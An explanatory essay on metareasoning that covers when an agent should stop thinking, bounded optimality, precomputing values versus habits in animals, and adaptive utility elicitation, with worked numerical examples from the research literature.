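Thinking often has a downside because it delays action. *Computational Limits*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes an algorithm that can return its best answer so far at any moment. The answers improve with time, but any given answer loses value the longer the agent waits. In the textbook's example, the agent does best to compute for about 2.5 units of time. If it computes for more than 4.3 units, it would have done better to act on its first guess. An agent in the middle of a decision doesn't know these times, so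 it has to estimate the effect of computing a little longer.

Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, describe Protos, a program that made such estimates for medical emergencies. In one simplified case, a patient has either a life-threatening breathing disorder, which calls for dangerous ventilation therapy, or a minor reaction that usually passes with little treatment. Ventilation is the better choice only if the probability of the severe disorder exceeds a threshold. Protos calculates upper and lower bounds on this probability, which converge on the exact value as the program runs. Meanwhile, a patient with the severe disorder gets worse and ventilation becomes less effective, so the threshold rises.

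Horvitz and Rutledge quantified the harm from delay by asking what risk of instant, painless death someone would accept to be rid of the emergency. They measured the answers in micromorts, one-in-a-million chances of death. Protos alternates between narrowing the bounds and estimating the value of another round, and stops when the estimate is zero or negative. In the breathing case, it stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against ventilation. Horvitz and Rutledge later ran the complete calculation, which supported the same choice. In another case, the upper bound fell below the threshold, so no further calculation could have changed the decision.

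These cases illustrate the method but don't show that the patients needed it. Horvitz and Rutledge acknowledge that other algorithms could solve the same problems faster than theirs. They chose theirs because its bounds tighten predictably.

### Why looking one step ahead can mislead

Protos estimates the value of the next round as if it had to act immediately afterwards. This reduces the computation needed, but a one-step estimate can miss the value of a series of calculations. Suppose job A is worth 10, and job B is worth 8 plus two unknown parts, the pension and the tax, each equally likely to add or subtract 1.5. Working out either part alone moves job B to 9.5 or 6.5. Both are below 10, so the choice stays the same. An agent that looks only one step ahead will therefore take job A at once, even though working out both parts could show that job B is worth 11.

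But one time in four both parts are favourable, and job B is worth 11. Doing both calculations raises the expected result by ¼ × 1 = 0.25. If each calculation lowers the result by c, doing both regardless is worthwhile when 2c is less than 0.25, or c is less than 1/8. It is better to start with the pension and stop if the result is bad, because job B can then be worth at most 8. This avoids the second calculation half the time, so the agent does 1.5 calculations on average, and calculating is worthwhile whenever c is less than 1/6.

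The one-step rule can stop too early but never too late. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the rule continues, the optimal policy does too. They also prove that stopping is optimal if the rule would stop both now and in every situation the agent could reach by computing further. The job example doesn't meet this condition. After a good result for the pension, the estimate for job B is 9.5 and calculating the tax will move it to 11 or 8, so the second calculation has a one-step value of 0.5 − c. The one-step rule would continue at that point, but it stops before reaching it.

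On average, an agent should not put more effort into a decision than the decision is worth, but in some cases it should. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal chance. Knowing the second option's success rate would raise the expected success rate of the agent's choice from 1/2 to 7/12, a gain of 1/12. If each simulation of the second option reduces the agent's utility by 0.001, Hay and colleagues' bound implies that the optimal policy runs at most 83 simulations on average. But a success followed by a failure returns the agent to the beliefs it started with, and this can happen repeatedly. The agent is then right to continue even if its simulations have already reduced its utility by more than 1/12, because that loss doesn't affect the value of the next simulation.

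Choosing what to compute next can be as hard as choosing when to stop. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and examining either one to learn its value subtracts 0.2 from the agent's result. With only these two options, the agent should examine the first one first, which gives an expected net result of 1.05, compared with about 1.01 for starting with the second. If a third option worth exactly 1 is added, starting with the second is better, at 1.2 compared with about 1.14. The third option changes which of the others the agent should examine first, even though its own value is already known. So the agent cannot in general give each option a fixed score and examine the options in order of score.

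### Deciding how long to think

Finding the threshold of 1/6 took more arithmetic than comparing 10 with 8. Someone who wants to think for exactly the right length of time has to work out how long that is. This also takes time, so they have to work out how long to spend on it, and so on. Gabaix and colleagues call this the infinite regress problem and cite earlier discussions by the economists Herbert Simon, Barton Lipman and John Conlisk.

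The higher levels may also be harder than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), apply this objection to type II rationality. To be type II rational, a chess program must examine whichever sequence of positions leads to the best move within the time limit, and finding that sequence may take longer than examining the positions. Good sensibly proposed only a fairly simple rule for controlling the search, but Russell and Subramanian point out that a standard applied to one decision at a time cannot justify the rule, because some other sequence of computations would have done better.

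One reply is to adopt a stopping rule that takes little computation, without asking each time whether to use it. Protos does this with its one-step estimate, and it accounts for the short time the estimate takes. Satisficing, in which the agent stops at the first option that reaches a preset aspiration level, takes even less computation. Simon proposed it as part of his account of bounded rationality, which was meant to suit the information and computing power that people actually have (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*).

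A fixed rule ends the regress but may perform poorly. Gabaix and colleagues, who use a one-step rule as a model of human thought, calculate that it would earn at least 91 per cent as much as optimal search in one class of games, but they note that it could lose almost everything in games designed to exploit its weakness. They also assume that applying the rule takes no effort, which they admit is unrealistic. An agent that wants to check whether its rule suits the problem has to reason about its own reasoning, which restarts the regress.

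The other reply is bounded optimality, which judges the agent's program instead of each act of reasoning. Eric Horvitz's page *Bounded optimality* dates the idea to a paper he published in 1987. Russell and Subramanian's definition starts with a machine M, the set L_M of all programs that can run on it, and a set of environments **E** with a probability for each. A program l has a value V(l, M, **E**), the expected utility of what happens when M runs it in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

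l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, **E**).

The time a program spends, including time spent deciding how long to think, affects what happens and therefore the program's value. If every more careful program would lose more through delay than it gained through better choices, a program with a crude stopping rule is optimal, and the rule doesn't have to be justified again at each decision.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a machine that sorts letters by reading their addresses, and must act on each letter before the next arrives. In a simple version, the designer has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the designer should install the slowest. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes only 30 per cent of the time,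 so its expected value is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes half the time, so its expected value is 0.25. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth the same, and no other sequence does better. Because the designer has already chosen how long the machine will compute, the machine never has to calculate the value of computation.

For a designer who doesn't know when letters will arrive, Russell and Subramanian construct a program that runs, in turn, the best procedures for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program designed for the actual pattern of arrivals. It still needs a warning when time is up. If there is no deadline but delay steadily reduces the value of the result, it needs an aspiration level at which to stop.

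The main difficulty with bounded optimality is finding the optimal program. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which is best for chess. The search also takes thought, which the definition doesn't count. Designers can spread that effort over many decisions, which reduces the effort per decision but doesn't remove the regress. The theory is also of little use to an agent that is already making a decision and can't replace its program.

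The definition ranks programs by a utility function over whole histories of the world, which creates a further complication for on-demand utilities. A good program might estimate values only when it needs them, without containing a utility function, but judging it by this definition still assumes that a complete one exists.

### Do people stop at the right time?

Gabaix and colleagues tested whether people look only one step ahead. They gave 129 Harvard students ten games, each with three projects. In one game, the students could take a safe project worth $1, or pay $1 to find out whether either of two risky projects was a winner. They could take a risky project only once they knew it had won.

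| Project | Prize | Chance of winning | One-step value of investigating | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1 | 100% | – | $1.00 |
| Long shot | $21 | 9% | $0.80 | $9.89 |
| Favourite | $10 | 76% | $5.84 | $8.68 |

The optimal strategy is to start with the project that has the highest index, which is the sure payment at which investigating it would just break even. An index works here, unlike in Hay and colleagues' example, because nobody can take a risky project without investigating it. The long shot has the highest index, although someone who looks only one step ahead would investigate the favourite first. If the long shot loses, the student can still investigate the favourite. But if the student starts with the favourite and it wins, the long shot is no longer worth investigating, since a 9 per cent chance of an extra $11 is worth 99 cents and investigating costs a dollar.

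In the five games where the two strategies differ, 63 per cent of first moves followed the one-step rule and 34 per cent followed the optimal strategy. But the one-step rule earns only slightly less. Given the prizes and probabilities, it averages $7.03 in the game above, compared with $7.11 for the optimal strategy, and the difference across all five games ranges from about 2 to 10 cents. A student who would rather lose a few cents than work out the optimal order may be type II rational. The experiment is good evidence that people look one step ahead when they would gain little by looking further, but weaker evidence about what they do when they would gain a lot.

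A second experiment, with 388 Harvard undergraduates, tested when people stop. Each game had eight rows of ten numbers, and the student chose one row and received its total in cents. The students could see the first column, and clicked the other boxes to open them one at a time. In one part, they had 25 minutes to divide among as many games as they liked, so time spent on one game left less for the others. Gabaix and colleagues used the payment the students expected to estimate the cost of opening a box at about half a cent. Their model evaluates only the next operation, but that operation can open several boxes in the same row, so the model would not have missed the combined value of the pension and the tax.

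With that cost, the model predicted about 16 boxes per game. The students opened 26, and would have earned more by opening fewer and playing more games. This surprised Gabaix and colleagues, because people in earlier search experiments had often stopped too soon. The model was better at predicting which games would get the most attention. Across 160 games, its predictions correlated at 0.66 with the number of boxes the students opened, while the correlation for the satisficing rules was close to zero. When the ratio of expected benefit to cost fell by one standard deviation, the chance of stopping more than doubled. The number of boxes a student had already opened had about half as much effect, although it has little bearing on what the next box is worth. Gabaix and colleagues could not compare the students with an optimal player because the optimal strategy was too hard to compute.

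Psychologists have since compared people with an optimal strategy for planning. Their participants moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web, gaining or losing 5 or 10 points at each circle. They could click on a circle to see its value before moving, but each click made them wait three seconds. Deciding where to click and when to stop is a far more complex problem than choosing the route, with over four billion states instead of 17.

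The 95 participants in the first experiment still did well. On average, their routes earned 0.92 points less than the best possible use of the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. Like the optimal strategy, they were more likely to stop when the best route they had found was well ahead of the next best, but they responded less strongly to this lead. In another experiment, 291 participants could click anywhere from the start. When the largest gains and losses were at the end of the web, they tended to look there first.

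In these experiments the optimal model predicted people's clicks much better than the one-step rule, the reverse of the result with the three projects. This may be because the one-step rule performs worse here. It loses a few cents with the projects, but a route's value depends on three circles, and one click often can't change the choice, just as the pension alone could not. The participants also had 25 rounds and saw their score after each. Neither result shows whether people think for the right length of time, because the psychologists fitted the cost of a click to each participant's behaviour. If someone clicked too much, the fitted cost would just be lower.

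It is unclear how people come so close to the optimal strategy, since nobody solves a problem with four billion states between clicks. The psychologists suggest that people may learn good strategies from experience. If so, by the time a decision comes up, people have already largely worked out how long to think about it.

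## When is it better to work values out in advance?

It pays to work out a value in advance if the decision is likely enough to arise and thinking on the spot would cause a costly delay. Suppose a decision will arise with probability p, thinking it through costs c, and leaving the thinking until the decision has arisen adds a delay cost d. Thinking ahead costs c whether or not the decision arises. Waiting costs c + d if it arises and nothing if it doesn't, so its expected cost is p(c + d). Thinking ahead is therefore cheaper when

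p > c/(c + d).

This break-even rule is simple arithmetic, not a published result. Suppose a tenant would need an evening to work out whether they could live on a ground floor, and count that evening as a loss of 1. If they wait until a ground-floor flat comes up, they may miss it while they think, which adds an average loss of 4, for a total of 5. They should think ahead if the chance of such a flat coming up is more than 1/5. Thinking ahead never beats waiting when delay does no harm, but even a very unlikely decision is worth preparing for when delay could be fatal, as it could for a driver whose brakes have failed.

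The rule also quantifies Ozzie Gooen's argument that agents needn't precompute utilities because they face so few of the decisions they could face. Suppose exactly one of a thousand equally likely decisions will arise. Preparing for all of them takes 1,000c of thinking. Waiting takes only c but adds a delay penalty of d, so full preparation is better only if d is more than 999 times c.

### Thinking before investing

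The rule treats c as fixed. But thinking about the future often delays what the agent is doing now, and how much the agent loses from the delay depends on what is delayed. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud analyse this trade-off in *Thinking Ahead* (working paper 2005, journal article 2009) for an agent deciding when to invest in a project.

The agent pays I to start the project. One period later the project turns out to be in one of two equally likely states. In either state the agent must choose between a safe action and a risky one. Suppose the safe action returns 7 and the risky one returns 12 or 4 with equal probability, independently in each state. The agent can find out the risky return by thinking, before or after investing. Each period of thought about one state succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails the agent can try again in the next period. The only drawback of thinking is delay,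 since a return that arrives one period later is worth only δ times as much.

If the agent succeeds at the first attempt, nothing is lost. If it succeeds at the second, the value falls by a factor of δ, and so on. On average, thinking until it succeeds multiplies the value of whatever is waiting by

λ + (1 − λ)δλ + (1 − λ)²δ²λ + … = λ/(1 − (1 − λ)δ).

With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, this adjusted rate is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.909, so solving one problem reduces the value it delays by about 9 per cent.

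An agent that knows what the risky action will return takes it when the return is 12, which is half the time, and otherwise takes the safe 7, for an average of 9.5. An agent that doesn't think always takes the risky action and averages 8. The 9 per cent loss reduces 9.5 to about 8.64, which is still more than 8, so thinking on the spot is worthwhile if the agent hasn't already done it.

The agent has three sensible plans. It can invest immediately and think only about the state that occurs. It can make a complete plan by thinking about both states before investing. Or it can go step by step, thinking about one state and investing straight away if the risky action there returns 12, but thinking about the other state first if it returns 4. The expected values of these plans, after subtracting the investment, are:

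| Cost of investing | On the spot | Step by step | Complete plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.77 | 5.55 | 5.41 |
| 5 | 2.77 | 2.95 | 2.93 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 2.08 | 2.11 |

Let r be the adjusted rate, H the high return, ν its probability, and m the average return with full knowledge, here 9.5. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud prove that the agent should think on the spot if

I ≤ rδ(m − νH/2)/(1 + r − νr),

and should plan completely if I ≥ δH/2. In the example, the agent thinks on the spot if the investment costs up to about 3.66, goes step by step from there to 5.4, and plans completely above 5.4. The analysis stops at 6.3, because it assumes that the investment would be profitable even if the agent always took the safe action.

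Expensive projects call for more planning because thinking before investing delays the payment as well as the return, so the agent loses only a share of the profit. An agent that invests first and thinks later delays the whole return, which is worth 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55 at the time of investing, and loses 0.78. If the investment costs 6, the profit is 2.55 and thinking about both states beforehand loses 0.44, so it is better to think first. If the investment costs 2, the profit is 6.55 and the loss rises to 1.14, so it is better to invest and then think about whichever state occurs.

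The break-even rule gives a similar answer. Thinking about one state in advance reduces the profit by about 9 per cent, while leaving it until later reduces the return by 9 per cent, but only half the time. So thinking ahead is better when the profit is less than half the return, which happens when the investment is more than about 4.28. The exact threshold is lower, at 3.66, mainly because the agent can stop after good news about one state.

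Stopping after good news resembles satisficing, but the agent doesn't need a preset aspiration level, because the losses from delay determine when it should stop. Good news makes the project more valuable and increases what the agent loses by delaying further. Bad news does the opposite, so a policy of stopping after bad news but continuing after good news is never optimal. This also means the agent shouldn't think about the first state in advance if it would then invest regardless of what it learned.

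In this example, when the agent thinks matters less than whether it thinks at all. If the investment costs 5, thinking on the spot is worth 0.18 less than going step by step, while never thinking is worth 0.75 less.

### Which decisions to leave until later

Quick thinkers leave more decisions until they arise, because thinking on the spot delays them less. The effect in the example is small. An agent with a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in each period thinks on the spot if the investment costs up to 3.55. With a 90 per cent chance, the limit is 3.87. The threshold for complete planning is 5.4 for both.

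A slightly less patient agent plans more. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.85, the two thresholds fall to about 3.35 and 5.1. The agent values future returns less, which reduces the profit that planning would delay. If it becomes much less patient than this, though, thinking on the spot is no longer worthwhile.

An agent that does think ahead should start with the states that are most likely, offer the highest returns, need the fastest response or pose the easiest problems. Starting with the easier of two problems makes no difference if the agent solves both before investing, but it lets the agent invest sooner if good news from the first lets it stop there. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud prove all four results for two states, and extend those for likelihood and returns to any number of states.

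With many possible states, the agent should invest at once and postpone all its thinking. Each state is so unlikely that preparing for it would rarely help, while every period of preparation delays the whole project. For N equally likely states, a safe return S and an investment cost I, investing at once is optimal whenever N is at least δS/(δS − I). Five states are enough if the investment costs 5, but the threshold rises to 21 if it costs 6.

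When a problem becomes overwhelming, the agent acts on its best guess, which Bolton and Faure-Grimaud see as one answer to the regress of deciding how to decide. This is safe in their model because the investment is profitable whatever the agent later learns. Someone choosing an irreversible career or operation may not have that assurance, and thinking first could keep them from making the wrong choice. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud expect their results to extend to projects that may lose money, since an agent that currently expects a loss gives up nothing by thinking before it invests. They acknowledge that the results could change if the agent must choose among several irreversible projects, because bad news about one might then be a reason to stop.

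Similarity between states also encourages the agent to stop thinking early. If a high return in one state makes a high return in the other much more likely, the agent may think about only one state before investing, then rely on the similarity if the other state occurs. It responds faster but makes more mistakes. It would look overconfident to an observer, although it has accepted the mistakes to save time.

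People writing contracts can put off decisions in much the same way. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2009), in *Satisficing Contracts*, show that if a foreseeable event is unlikely or distant enough, two business partners may leave their response to it out of their contract and specify only who will decide what to do if it happens. They cite evidence that venture capital investors generally add exit rights in later financing rounds, when exit has become more pressing. This fits the theory, though investors could have other reasons to wait, such as gaining bargaining power as the company comes to need more money.

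### Using idle time

The investor in this model can either think or act in each period, but real agents often have time when there is nothing to act on. A tenant waiting for a bus can think about ground-floor flats without delaying anything, which brings c close to zero. Under the break-even rule, it is then worth preparing for almost any decision in which delay would matter, so the agent needs to know which to prepare for first.

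In *Models of Continual Computation* (1997), Eric Horvitz introduced "continual computation", in which a computer uses the idle time between problems to work on those likely to come next. His *Principles and applications of continual computation* (2001) proves that to minimise the expected wait, the computer should work on the most likely problem until it has solved it, then move on to the next most likely, however long each problem takes. Suppose the next problem will be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A takes 30 minutes, B takes 5, and the computer has 10 idle minutes. Spending all 10 on A saves 0.6 × 10 = 6 minutes on average, while finishing B and then spending 5 minutes on A saves 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 5 minutes.

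If some delays do more harm than others, the computer should rank problems by their probability times the harm done by a minute's delay. Suppose A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, but a minute's delay does twice as much harm for B. If A's harm counts as 1, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.8, so B comes first. The probabilities don't have to be exact, as long as the ranking is right.

Both results assume that every minute of preparation saves a minute later. If early work on a problem is more valuable than later work, the computer should switch between problems. Horvitz applies this to a web browser that loads pages before the user asks for them. The first screenful of text usually matters most, so the browser may do better loading the tops of several likely pages than loading one page with all its pictures.

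A medical diagnosis program can also work in advance, while a doctor carries out a test it has recommended. The program has already calculated the probability of each result in order to choose the test, so it can work out what to recommend after each one, starting with the most likely.

Preparation is worth less if the agent can meet its deadlines anyway. *Investigations of Continual Computation* (Shahaf and Horvitz, 2009) considers problems that are worthless unless the computer solves them within a fixed time of their arriving. If a problem takes 5 minutes and the deadline is 6 minutes after arrival, the computer doesn't need to prepare. If it takes 10, the computer should do exactly 4 minutes of work beforehand, because with less it would miss the deadline and more would add nothing. Choosing which problems to prepare for is then the knapsack problem, with idle time in place of the weight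 limit. Finding the best way to use idle time can therefore be as hard as solving the problems themselves.

A calculation is more worth doing in advance when several possible problems require it. If only one of those problems will arise, the probability that the calculation will be useful is the sum of their probabilities. The tenant may be unlikely to see any particular suburban flat, but knowing the time and cost of the train into the city will help them judge any flat in the suburbs. An agent can therefore prepare the components that many decisions share and combine them when a decision arises.

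Shahaf and Horvitz simulated a program that keeps copies of web pages. Continual computation, which also prepares for future requests, usually produced 10 to 30 per cent more utility than working only on requests that had already arrived. The advantage grew with idle time. Continual computation did worse at some moments, because current requests waited while the program prepared for future ones. The probabilities came from observations of real web pages, but the requests and utilities were partly artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to other kinds of decision.

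Results also take up memory. Horvitz treats choosing which to keep as another knapsack problem, in which each result has a size and an expected future benefit. And a result may be out of date by the time the agent uses it. Shahaf and Horvitz's program earns a reward for a page only if its stored copy is still current, so a popular page that changes constantly may be less worth storing than an unpopular one that rarely changes.

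The break-even rule can take account of this. Let q be the probability that a stored value is still right when the decision arises, and suppose the agent can tell when it isn't and will then think again. Thinking ahead now costs c + p(1 − q)(c + d) on average, so it pays only if

pq > c/(c + d).

If the threshold is 0.2 and a ground-floor flat will come up with probability 0.3, the tenant should work out its value in advance. But if there is an even chance that their circumstances will have changed by then, pq is only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so they should wait. An agent that can't tell when a value has gone out of date also risks acting on the old value.

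### Habits as stored values

Animals can store values without setting aside time to work them out. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever can gradually learn a value for pressing it, and use that value the next time it sees a lever. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) compares learning a value this way with computing it from knowledge of what the lever does.

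They describe both methods with the same equation. Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in situation s, and T(s, a, s′) the probability that the action leads to situation s′. Then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the situations that could follow, and the chain ends at an outcome such as eating a pellet. A rat that computes values, which psychologists call goal-directed, uses what it has learned about T to look ahead to the outcome. A rat that relies on caching, or habit, stores Q itself. It updates the value of each action from experience, using the stored value of the next situation in place of everything that might follow. This requires no look-ahead, but the stored number contains no information about which outcome made the action valuable.

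Psychologists can tell the two methods apart by changing the value of the outcome. In a typical experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet. Pressing the lever and entering the magazine each come to have a value of 1. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, for example by letting the rats eat their fill of them. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams that paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rats then return to the lever, which no longer delivers food, so they can't update its stored value by tasting the unpleasant pellet after pressing. A rat that computes values will press less because it sees that the lever leads to something it no longer wants, but a rat that relies on the cache still has a value of 1 for the lever, even though it knows that the pellets are bad.

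Rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training, but they keep pressing after extensive training. If they have learned two actions that produce two different foods, however, they remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Magazine entry, which comes just before the food, also seems to remain sensitive, though Daw and colleagues find that evidence less persuasive. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports the same sensitivity in mice after limited training. Each mouse was tested after 45 minutes of access to the flavour it had worked for and after the same access to a different flavour, and the mice pressed less in the first case.

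Brain damage can disable one method while the other still guides behaviour. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in habits, remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, makes them insensitive even after moderate training. This is strong evidence that the two methods rely on separate mechanisms.

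Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain uses whichever method estimates an action's value with less uncertainty. Early in training, that method is computation, because one new observation about the lever can immediately affect the values of all the actions that lead to it, while a cache passes the information back one step at a time. With more training, the cache becomes reliable, but computation still adds some error at every step. The brain therefore switches to the cache for the lever, which is two steps from the food, but not for the magazine, which is one step away. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, so computation remains less uncertain for longer.

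Simulations of this theory reproduced the pattern in the experiments, but they are weak evidence that uncertainty determines which method is used. Daw and colleagues aimed to explain the general pattern and didn't try to fit the data closely. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* instead assumes that habits are fast and planning is accurate, and its model was tested on the same effect of training. If both theories predict that effect, observing it doesn't show which is right. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to change the time available while keeping uncertainty the same, or the reverse.

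Researchers can also mistake a computed choice for a habit in these experiments. If the outcome wasn't devalued enough, someone may keep acting because they still want it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that this leads researchers to misclassify goal-directed actions as habits. Experimenters therefore need to check that the outcome has lost its value before they conclude that behaviour has become habitual.

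### When stored values go out of date

A stored value can become wrong because the agent's wants change or because the world changes. Drummond and Niv describe a test for each, using a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. In the first, the rat no longer wants the food because it is full. In the second, it still wants the food, but the lever no longer produces it. A goal-directed rat that knows about the change should press less in both cases. A stored value for pressing the lever won't change until the rat has new experience of pressing it.

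Tracking uncertainty only partly protects against outdated cached values. Because values might change, Daw and colleagues' model gives older observations less weight and never becomes completely certain. But the cache doesn't become more uncertain when the food loses its value, because it has no record that the lever's value came from that food. After long training, the cache can therefore be the less uncertain of the two methods even when its value for the lever is wrong.

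An agent can reduce this problem by storing what its actions lead to instead of their final values. If a rat remembers that the lever produces pellets, it has to change only its value for pellets when it falls ill. It can then recompute the value of the lever, the magazine and anything else that leads to pellets. The tenant can do the same by storing the length of a commute separately from how much they mind commuting. If they start working from home, they can revise only the second. However, an agent that does this has to combine the parts again for each decision.

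Daw and colleagues point out that caching has an advantage when one situation can lead to many others, because looking ahead then means following many branches. Computing has an advantage when many situations lead to the same one, because a single discovery about that situation can correct the values of all those that lead to it. Frequent, unexpected changes also favour computing, for the same reason that they lower q.

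The agent can also look ahead a few steps and use stored values for what lies beyond, as a chess program scores the positions at the end of its search. Daw and colleagues suggest that the agent could compare the uncertainties at each step and continue only while the likely improvement was worth the time or energy. Looking ahead corrects for changes within the steps searched, but not for changes beyond them. For example, animals will learn a new response to obtain a signal that once accompanied food, even if experimenters have since devalued the food. They may correctly work out that the response produces the signal, but rely on an outdated stored value for the signal.

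## Which utilities are worth asking about?

So far the agent has been estimating its own utilities. A doctor, a letting agent or a recommendation program has to estimate someone else's, and often the only way is to ask. Researchers call this utility elicitation. Questions take the other person's time and patience, so the adviser should ask only when the answer could change its recommendation.

### Finding an interval

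Suppose a rental firm scores its three cars out of ten for comfort and economy. A customer's utility for a car is a weighted sum of the two scores, with weight w on comfort and 1 − w on economy.

| Car | Comfort | Economy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 2 + 6w |
| B | 5 | 6 | 6 − w |
| C | 3 | 7 | 7 − 4w |

A and B are equally good when w is 4/7, and B and C when w is 1/3. So A is best for a customer whose w is above 4/7, C is best below 1/3, and B is best in between. Customers with weights of 0.6 and 0.95 should take the same car, so the adviser gains nothing from a question that tells them apart. Finding w to two decimal places by repeated halving takes about seven yes-or-no questions, but finding the right interval takes at most two. (With three cars the adviser could simply ask which one the customer prefers. That stops working when there are thousands of cars, or when the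 customer can't easily foresee what each option will lead to.)

The adviser can also skip any feature that none of the available cars has. Craig Boutilier, in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002), observes that the utilities of impossible outcomes don't affect a decision. He adds that even relevant utilities may make so little difference that asking about them isn't worth the effort.

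### The expected value of a question

To decide whether a question is worth asking, the adviser needs some idea of what the answer will be. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, give the adviser a probability distribution over the person's possible utility functions, which it can estimate from the answers of similar people. The expected value of asking whether a utility u is at least s is

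P(u ≥ s) × EU(best choice after "yes") + P(u < s) × EU(best choice after "no") − EU(best choice now),

where EU is expected utility given what the adviser knows at that point. This is the one-step value of computation, before costs, with a question in place of a calculation.

Suppose the adviser considers every w from 0 to 1 equally likely. At the average w of 0.5, B is worth 5.5 and the other two cars are worth 5 each, so the adviser recommends B if it asks nothing. If it asks whether w is above 1/2, it is asking whether the customer would give up a point of economy for a point of comfort. If the customer says yes, the average w rises to 0.75 and A is best, at 6.5. If the customer says no, the average falls to 0.25 and C is best, at 6. The expected value is then 6.25, so the question is worth 0.75. Knowing w exactly would be worth only a little more, about 0.81.

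The best cut-off for this first question is 1/2, even though B is the best car both just above and just below that value. The adviser will recommend A or C, depending on the answer, and those two cars are equally good at 1/2. Asking about 4/7 instead is worth slightly less, at 0.72. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best cut-off is always a point where two strategies have equal expected utility, so the adviser has to check only a limited number of cut-offs.

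Their procedure stops asking questions when the expected loss falls below a chosen threshold. The expected loss is the average, over the utility functions the person might have, of how much worse the recommendation is than the best option. The expected loss is about 0.04 if the customer says yes and the adviser recommends A, and about 0.08 if the customer says no and the adviser recommends C. With a threshold of 0.05, the adviser would stop after a yes but ask another question after a no.

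Chajewska and colleagues tested the procedure on decisions about prenatal diagnosis. A pregnant woman could have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither, and then decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, but the riskier one is more accurate and available earlier. Doctors had been recommending testing for all women over 35, but in this model the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

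The model had 108 outcomes. The usual way to measure an outcome's utility is the standard gamble, a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. If the person is indifferent when p is 0.8, the outcome has a utility of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An interviewer normally varies p until the person is indifferent, then moves to the next outcome. Chajewska and colleagues' program asks about one value of p, then chooses the most valuable next question, which is often about a different outcome.

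They had utility functions from 51 women. They estimated the distribution from four fifths of them and tested the program on the rest, with these results:

| Stopping threshold | Average number of questions | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

The ranges cover mothers of different ages. A handful of questions was usually enough, and the longest interview took 16 with either threshold. However, the answers came from the women's stored utilities, so the test did not account for fatigue or changes of mind. The looser threshold also left one case with a loss of 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the best and worst outcomes.

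### Limiting the worst loss

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, argue that a recommendation with a low expected loss is cold comfort to somebody for whom it turns out badly. They also consider it hard to find a reasonable probability distribution over the utility functions of many different people. Their adviser keeps only a set U of utility functions that are compatible with the answers so far. The maximum regret of an option x is its largest possible shortfall,

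MR(x) = max over u in U, and over available options x′, of [u(x′) − u(x)],

and the adviser recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. This is the minimax regret rule.

If w could be anything from 0 to 1, A could fall short of the best car by as much as 5, because when w is 0, A is worth 2 and C is worth 7. C could also fall short by 5, when w is 1. B can fall short by at most 3, so the adviser recommends B. If it then learns that w is above 1/2, it switches to A, and if it learns that w is below 1/2, it switches to C. In either case, the new choice can be at most 0.5 worse than the best car. A second question, about 4/7 in the first case or 1/3 in the second, removes the remaining regret.

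Here the two rules lead to the same question and recommendations, but they can differ. Suppose the adviser assigns a 90 per cent probability to w being 0.1 and a 10 per cent probability to it being 0.9. C then has a higher expected utility than B (6.28 against 5.82), but minimax regret still selects B because it doesn't use these probabilities. Boutilier and colleagues mention the common criticism that minimax regret is too cautious.

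They also mention that it violates the principle of irrelevant alternatives: adding an option the adviser won't recommend can change its choice among the others. If only B and C are available and w is unknown, B can fall short by up to 1 and C by up to 2, so the adviser recommends B. If we add a car D that scores 0 for comfort and 9 for economy, B can fall short of D by up to 3, C can fall short of D by up to 2, and D can fall short of B by up to 5. The adviser therefore switches from B to C, although it has learned nothing new about the customer.

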